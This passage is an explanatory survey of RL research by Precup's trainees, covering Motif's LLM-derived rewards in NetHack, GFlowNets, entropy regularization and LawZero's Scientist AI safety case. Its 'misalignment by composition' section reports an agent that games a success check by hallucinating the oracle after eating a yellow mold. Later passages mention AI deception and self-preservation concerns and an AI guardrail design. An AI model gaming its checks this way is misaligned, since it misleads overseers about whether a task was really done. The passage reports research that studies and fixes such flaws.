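A message whose reward is 1 higher than another's should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons. To reduce noise, the researchers set the lower half of the rewards to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so that the agent would not keep repeating itself. They then trained the agent on this reward with an ordinary RL algorithm, without using the LLM to choose moves.

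An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both rewards did better still. Motif also made progress on the tasks of reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels. Agents trained on the task reward never succeeded at these, with or without a standard bonus for novelty. On the easiest descent task, Motif learned faster than the novelty method, but its final performance was lower. One reason for the gains is that the LLM's preferences reflect what an event may lead to, so the agent earns a reward for opening a door before it has found anything behind it.

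Some of the behaviour was also closer to what people would want. The player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The agent trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on Motif's reward, though the second figure varied widely between runs. Changing the prompt to ask for combat led to 150% more kills, but it also produced a reward function that encouraged attacks on the pet.

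### Misalignment by composition

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. An agent trained on both the task reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to hallucinate the oracle instead of finding it. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The program that checked for success relied on appearance, so it marked the task complete.

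Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately produce unwanted behaviour together. The agent trained only on the task reward never found the trick. Motif's reward encouraged exploration and survival, which gave the agent trained on both rewards the skills to exploit a flaw in the task reward.

That flaw was there all along, so "harmless alone" partly means that the agent trained on the task reward was too weak to do harm. The finding still matters for testing, because neither trying each reward separately nor checking the success rate would have exposed the problem.

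A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon as intended. Klissarov and colleagues also closed the loophole by not counting successes during hallucination. Motif could still solve the task, but less often, so the 30% figure is not the rate at which it really found the oracle.

On a personal page, Klissarov names both Precup and Machado as doctoral supervisors and describes a growing interest in "agents whose behaviour we can interpret and align". In 2026 Klissarov worked at Google DeepMind on learning from language feedback.

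Khetarpal had earlier worked on safety with Arushi Jain and Precup. Their *Safe Option-Critic* (2018) penalised options for large variation in their TD errors, to steer the agent towards states where it could predict the results of its behaviour.

### Building skills from descriptions

Motif gave an agent one reward for the whole game. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used the same method to build separate skills, each an option. A person describes the skills in ordinary language, and an LLM's preferences supply a reward for each one. A larger LLM writes code that determines when each skill may start and when it stops. It also writes a policy for choosing among the skills during training. RL then trains the skills.

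The researchers described five skills for NetHack. The Discoverer explores, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. When a user sets a new task, the LLM writes a program to combine the skills, with no further training. The table shows how often each method reached three places in the game.

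| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained per task | RL on task reward and score | LLM choosing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed three multi-stage tasks in 24.8%, 7.9% and 7.1% of attempts. One required the agent to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there once it was hungry, and then reach Delphi. Motif scored zero on all three tasks, as did the LLM choosing moves and a third method that users can instruct in language.

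The agent had to practise all five skills in the same game. When it practised each one in a separate game, most failed to develop. An agent practising only the Worshipper skill, for example, could not explore and so rarely found an altar. When the skills shared a game, the agent learned the simpler ones first, and these took it to places where it could practise the others.

The results show how useful a good set of skills can be, but they don't show that an agent can discover one unaided, because the researchers chose skills that suited NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can only do what combinations of its skills allow. The designer therefore has a larger role than in option-critic, though describing a skill takes far less work than programming it.

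### When options repay their cost

In their 2025 survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov and colleagues list benefits of options besides passing information about rewards back to earlier states faster. An agent can explore by committing to a course of action instead of dithering from step to step, and it can reuse skills in new tasks. Options may also make behaviour easier to follow, since a person can understand "reach the stairs" more easily than a list of forces on a robot's joints.

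None of this guarantees a benefit, and options that suit a problem badly can slow learning down. A skill for opening doors saves an agent a lot of learning, but it can fail on a door that sticks and needs to be jiggled. According to the survey, finding good options can also take more data and computation than solving the task directly with one-step actions.

Suppose finding a set of options takes a million steps of experience. If each new task then takes 200,000 steps instead of 300,000, the agent needs ten tasks to make up for those million steps. An agent with only one task would learn it in fewer steps without options. According to the survey, options should therefore be most useful when an agent faces many related tasks, or when it can draw on existing data or an LLM instead of starting from scratch.

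The cheetah experiment fits that account. PPO did better while there was only one task, but the agent with options overtook it after the task changed. MaestroMotif had both advantages, an LLM's knowledge and a series of tasks on which to reuse its skills. However, its success rates don't account for the training those skills required, so we can't tell from them how many tasks it would take to make that training worthwhile.

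## What did trainees work on outside option learning?

Zafarali Ahmed worked with Khetarpal and Precup on affordances, but is better known for a study of why randomness helps an agent learn. Emmanuel Bengio first studied a weakness of TD learning, then helped invent GFlowNets, which generate varied candidates for uses such as drug design. André Barreto worked on reusing knowledge between tasks, Borja Balle on privacy, and Pablo Samuel Castro on measuring how similar two states are.

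### Ahmed and the shape of the objective

Many RL algorithms improve a policy by gradient ascent. If each setting of the policy's parameters is a location in a landscape, and the height there is the expected return, the algorithm climbs in the steepest direction and can get stuck on a low hill or a plateau.

Researchers often use entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

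r + τH, where H = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

H is the entropy of the policy in state s, and τ (tau) sets the size of the bonus. With four actions, H is 1.39 if the agent chooses evenly, and about 0.17 if it picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. The usual explanation for the bonus is that it encourages exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Nicolas Le Roux, Mohammad Norouzi and Dale Schuurmans asked whether it also changes the optimization landscape. Ahmed did the work at Google Research. Precup was not an author, though the paper thanks Bacon for teaching Ahmed another proof of a basic theorem about policy gradients.

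They began with a five-by-five grid that had a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. Because they knew exactly how the grid worked, they could calculate the gradient without collecting experience from the agent. About 25% of random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus that shrank during training. Since the gradient was already exact, better data from exploration can't explain the improvement.

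To see what had changed, the researchers took a small step from a policy in a random direction, then an equal step in the opposite direction. The difference between the two changes in return measures the slope, and their sum measures the curvature. For example, changes of +0.3 and −0.5 differ by 0.8, which indicates a slope, and add up to −0.2, which indicates downward curvature. At the policy that went to the smaller reward, no sampled direction increased the return. With the entropy bonus, many did. A valley of poor policies had also separated the two solutions, and more randomness smoothed the path between them.

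The researchers then trained simulated robots, using σ (sigma) to control how random their movements were. In Hopper and Walker, the more random policies ended with average rewards two to eight times as high as those trained with σ at 0.1. Training could also take steps ten times as large when σ was 1, apparently because the landscape's curvature varied less. But in HalfCheetah, randomness hardly affected the landscape, and all the policies reached similar rewards.

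This is good evidence that entropy can smooth the objective in some environments, but it doesn't rule out that entropy also helps through exploration. The robot experiments had only five runs per setting, and randomly chosen directions can miss the one that matters. In one Hopper experiment, the researchers found a steadily rising path from a poor policy to a good one, but they already knew where the good policy was, while an agent would have to find it.

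Ahmed later worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini language models. Mila lists the Gemini 1.5 technical report among Ahmed's publications, but it has hundreds of authors, so it is hard to tell from authorship what Ahmed contributed.

### Why TD learning generalises poorly

A lookup table stores a separate value for each state, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so what it learns about one can help or harm its estimates for others. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured this effect, called interference, as the inner product of two gradients:

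ρ = ∇J₁ · ∇J₂

J₁ and J₂ are the network's errors on two examples. Suppose the network has two weights and the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then the interference ρ is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Despite the name, positive interference is helpful, because a small gradient step that reduces the first error also reduces the second. If the second gradient were (−1, 2), ρ would be 0 and the step would barely affect the second error, as in a lookup table.

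The researchers compared image classifiers with RL agents that had to identify the same images. An agent could see only a small window at first, and moved it to reveal more before naming the object. The researchers then measured the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones.

Low interference went with a small gap among classifiers but a large gap among TD agents with enough training data, which suggests that those agents were memorising. The pattern among TD agents was strong only between agents trained on the same amount of data. Two regression tasks, in which networks learned to predict numbers, gave mixed results, so the clear contrast is between TD learning and classification rather than supervised learning as a whole.

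The researchers found more direct evidence in three Atari games. They updated a network on one moment of a game and checked its error at moments up to 30 steps before and after. When the network was learning fixed values from an already trained agent, the update also reduced the error at nearby moments. With Q-learning, this reduction was less than a tenth as large.

Bengio and the other researchers suspected bootstrapping, which corrects one estimate using another. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1, and a network values six successive states at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. TD learning moves each estimate towards the next, so the first five should all rise, and correcting one can help its neighbours. If the values are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 instead, the first, third and fifth estimates should rise, while the second and fourth should fall. If the network treats neighbouring states as similar, correcting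 one estimate then makes the next one worse. Over time, the network may learn to treat neighbouring states as unrelated.

Results with TD(λ), a version of TD learning that can rely more on actual rewards and less on guesses, support this explanation. The less it relied on guesses, the better the gradients of neighbouring states agreed. Bengio and colleagues concede that the mechanism is not fully understood, but later work supports the basic finding. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that TD-trained agents make updates much like those of a lookup table, whereas in policy-gradient training an update on one state has a large effect on others.

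### Sampling in proportion to reward

Bengio's next project started from a problem in drug discovery. Researchers test molecules in batches, often chosen with a fast computer model. The model makes mistakes, so a batch of near-identical molecules is risky. An ordinary RL agent tends to produce such a batch because it looks for the highest score and settles on one or a few molecules.

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds objects step by step and samples each with probability proportional to its reward. If three objects have rewards of 1, 2 and 7, a GFlowNet picks them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, while a reward maximiser always picks the third. Raising the rewards to a power above 1 makes the GFlowNet favour high-reward objects more strongly. With the fourth power, the rewards become 1, 16 and 2,401, and it picks the third object 99.3% of the time.

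*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Emmanuel Bengio and Mila founder Yoshua Bengio contributed the original idea. Emmanuel Bengio also ran the main molecule experiments, and Precup was one of three supervisors.

However, an agent can often build the same object in several ways, for instance by adding the parts of a molecule in a different order. If two routes lead to the second object and the agent samples routes in proportion to reward, it counts that object twice, and the probabilities become 8%, 33% and 58%. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of a molecule, so the agent would sample large molecules too often and small ones too rarely.

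A GFlowNet avoids this by treating the routes as a network of pipes. Water enters at the start and leaves at each finished object, in an amount equal to the object's reward. At every state s after the start, the flow must match:

total flow into s = R(s) + total flow out of s

R(s) is the reward, which is 0 for an unfinished object. The agent chooses each step in proportion to the flow along it. In the example, let the first step go left or right. Left leads to the first or second object, and right to the second or third. One set of flows that works is:

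| Step | Flow | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Start to left | 2 | 20% |
| Start to right | 8 | 80% |
| Left to first object | 1 | 50% |
| Left to second object | 1 | 50% |
| Right to second object | 1 | 12.5% |
| Right to third object | 7 | 87.5% |

The agent reaches the second object with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2, as it should.

The agent learns to predict the flows with a neural network. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the flow into and out of each state. It uses logarithms because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than those near the end. As in TD learning, training adjusts each state's estimate using the estimates for neighboring states. Bengio and colleagues proved that if the flows match everywhere, the agent samples objects in exact proportion to their reward. The agent can also learn from objects built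 by a different policy, provided that policy tries a wide enough range of them.

### The molecule experiments

The agent built molecules from ready-made fragments, with up to 10¹⁶ possible states and 100 to 2,000 actions in each. The reward was another network's prediction of how strongly a molecule would bind to a particular protein. The researchers compared the GFlowNet with PPO, the RL algorithm that Khetarpal also used as a baseline, and with MARS, which searches by randomly changing molecules.

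In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with scores above 8. The 300,000 molecules used to train the scoring network included only 233 with scores that high, and the GFlowNet found 39 of those. Its high-scoring molecules had more than 1,500 different core structures, compared with fewer than 100 for MARS. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between its top 1,000 molecules was 0.44, compared with 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO.

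In a second experiment, each method proposed 200 molecules per round and learned from a docking program's scores. The GFlowNet consistently beat MARS and random selection. PPO's training was too unstable to give a result.

These results show that a GFlowNet can search a scoring model thoroughly, but not that it can find drugs. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and the score did not account for toxicity or how hard a molecule would be to produce. Bengio later worked on ease of production in *SynFlowNet*, whose agent builds molecules using only ingredients that chemists can buy and reactions they can carry out.

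The method also inherited bootstrapping, which Bengio and colleagues warned might limit it, citing the earlier interference paper. In 2022 Emmanuel Bengio co-wrote a paper on an alternative called trajectory balance, which applies a single condition to a whole route. The total flow times the probability of each step must equal the object's reward times the share of its flow that arrives by that route. For the route to the second object through the right-hand state, 10 × 0.8 × 0.125 and 2 × 0.5 both equal 1.

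Others have since used GFlowNets to design biological sequences, reconstruct evolutionary trees and fine-tune language models, according to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026). *GFlowPO* (2026) adds red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a language model misbehave, where finding many different prompts is also more useful than finding one.

### Are GFlowNets a form of entropy-regularized RL?

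An agent trained with an entropy bonus also samples, because the bonus keeps it from always choosing the best option. If an object's reward is r and the bonus has weight α, the best policy follows each route to it with probability proportional to e^(r/α). The 2021 paper already noted that this gives the same result as a GFlowNet when there is only one route to each object. When there are several, ordinary entropy-regularized RL counts the object once for each route.

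Changing the reward fixes that. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extended a correction that other researchers had proposed. In the example, the RL agent's reward for the second object is ln 2, with α at 1, so each of the two routes has a weight of 2. Adding ln ½ to the reward for each route reduces its weight to 1, which returns the object's total weight to 2. With this correction, trajectory balance is equivalent to path consistency learning, an existing RL method. Two co-authors of this challenge to GFlowNets, Precup and Yoshua Bengio, had helped create them.

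They returned to the question in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025). Relative trajectory balance (RTB) is a method for fine-tuning a generative model towards higher rewards while preserving some of its original behaviour. Emmanuel Bengio was one of the researchers who introduced RTB in 2024. They presented it as an alternative to RL with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, and argued that such RL methods gave inaccurate results.

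Deleu, Nouri, Yoshua Bengio and Precup proved that RTB minimises the same quantity as Trust-PCL, an RL algorithm from 2018, apart from a constant factor:

Loss of Trust-PCL = α² × loss of RTB

A constant factor doesn't change which model is best. They also re-examined an experiment in which RTB had reproduced a pattern of 25 clusters while RL had missed some of them. The RL method had used a reward that led to a different pattern. With the right reward, REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992, did as well as RTB. REINFORCE learned from data from a different policy, using a correction that Precup, Sutton and Singh published in 2000.

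The objection is therefore mathematically correct. The earlier molecule experiments compare a GFlowNet only with particular RL algorithms, so they do not show that RL in general is bad at producing variety. The idea of flows was still useful because it dealt with multiple routes before researchers had worked out how to correct the reward. Deleu and colleagues also expect RTB, or Trust-PCL, to have clearer advantages over simpler RL methods on harder tasks. Emmanuel Bengio and Bacon also co-authored a 2024 paper on the connection between GFlowNets and entropy-regularized RL.

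### From drug design to LawZero

After the doctorate, Emmanuel Bengio worked on GFlowNets and drug discovery at Valence Labs, part of the biotechnology company Recursion. *Action Abstractions for Amortized Sampling* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, is close to the subject of Precup's thesis. It describes a method that finds action sequences shared by many high-reward routes and turns each into a single action. According to the abstract on Mila's *Emmanuel Bengio* page, this helped the agent find varied high-reward objects with less experience.

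Emmanuel Bengio is a staff machine learning scientist at LawZero and previously worked at Recursion, according to the English version of his Mila page. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 because he was concerned that the most capable AI systems were showing signs of deception and self-preservation.

LawZero proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Yoshua Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case. Its first requirement is that the training data distinguish facts from claims. If a company states that its dam is safe, the data should record that the company said so, not that the dam is safe. The second is that training reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for the effects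 of its answers. Training it this way gives it no incentive to choose answers that would bring about a particular outcome. The predictor could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the harm an action might cause and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

Such a predictor would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that very few possible predictors would do this and that the training does not favour them. They prove from these and other assumptions that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

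LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The paper also specifies what separating facts from claims should achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals were possible. Critics doubt that the approach would work so well in practice or be ready in time to matter.

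Emmanuel Bengio did not co-write the safety case, which has 16 authors, or any of the three papers on LawZero's *Research* page. It is also unclear whether Scientist AI uses GFlowNets. Its Explainer, a trained model that proposes statements that might help answer a question, could be a GFlowNet, since GFlowNets can learn to sample many plausible explanations instead of only the best one. GFlowNets are related to RL, but that would not automatically rule them out. The safety case excludes rewards that give the predictor preferences about the future of the world, whereas a GFlowNet's reward could measure only how well an explanation fits the data.

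### Barreto, Balle and Castro

André Barreto was a postdoctoral fellow under Precup and Pineau, according to McGill University, and later joined DeepMind. Barreto is best known for successor features, which let an agent reuse what it has learned when the reward changes. An ordinary value function combines what will happen with how much it is worth. Successor features keep the two apart:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

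Here ψ (psi) is the expected discounted amount of each feature the agent will encounter under its policy, and w is what each feature is worth. Suppose a policy will collect three apples and one pear, after discounting. If an apple is worth 1 and a pear 5, the policy's value is 8. If w changes so that an apple is worth 4 and a pear 0, the policy's value is 12, and the agent can work this out without new experience. An agent that knows several policies can compare them under the new w and choose the action that looks best. The method depends on having features that can describe the new reward.

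Borja Balle was a postdoc under Precup, Pineau and Prakash Panangaden, a McGill computer scientist. Balle, who also later joined DeepMind, works on differential privacy, which limits what a program's output can reveal about any one person in its data. Adding or removing one person's record may multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, which is an increase of up to about 10.5% when ε is 0.1. In 2016 Balle, Maziar Gomrokchi and Precup applied differential privacy to estimating the value of a policy, so that the estimates would not expose the individual records behind them. Balle and Precup also co-supervised a doctoral student, Jonathan Lebensold.

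Pablo Samuel Castro took a doctorate with Precup and Panangaden. McGill University lists Castro only among master's graduates, but Mila's *Pablo Samuel Castro* page confirms the doctorate. Castro's research in this period concerned bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states behave. Norman Ferns, a master's student of the same two supervisors, had developed them with Precup and Panangaden. If actions have no random effects, the distance between states s and t is

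d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γd(s′, t′) ]

where s′ and t′ are the states that follow. If an action's rewards differ by 1, the next states are 2 apart and γ is 0.9, that action contributes 2.8. The distance is the largest such contribution from any action, and the best achievable values of the two states cannot differ by more than that. An agent can therefore treat states that are close together as nearly the same, even if they look different. Castro and Precup used these distances to transfer a policy from one problem to another.

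Castro is now a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in Montreal and an adjunct professor at the University of Montreal. *A Comedy of Estimators*, a recent paper on Castro's Mila page, examines the KL penalty in RL for language models. Many programs estimate the penalty in a way that gives the wrong gradient, which can make training unstable. The models trained with the corrected gradient did better on tasks both like and unlike those in training.
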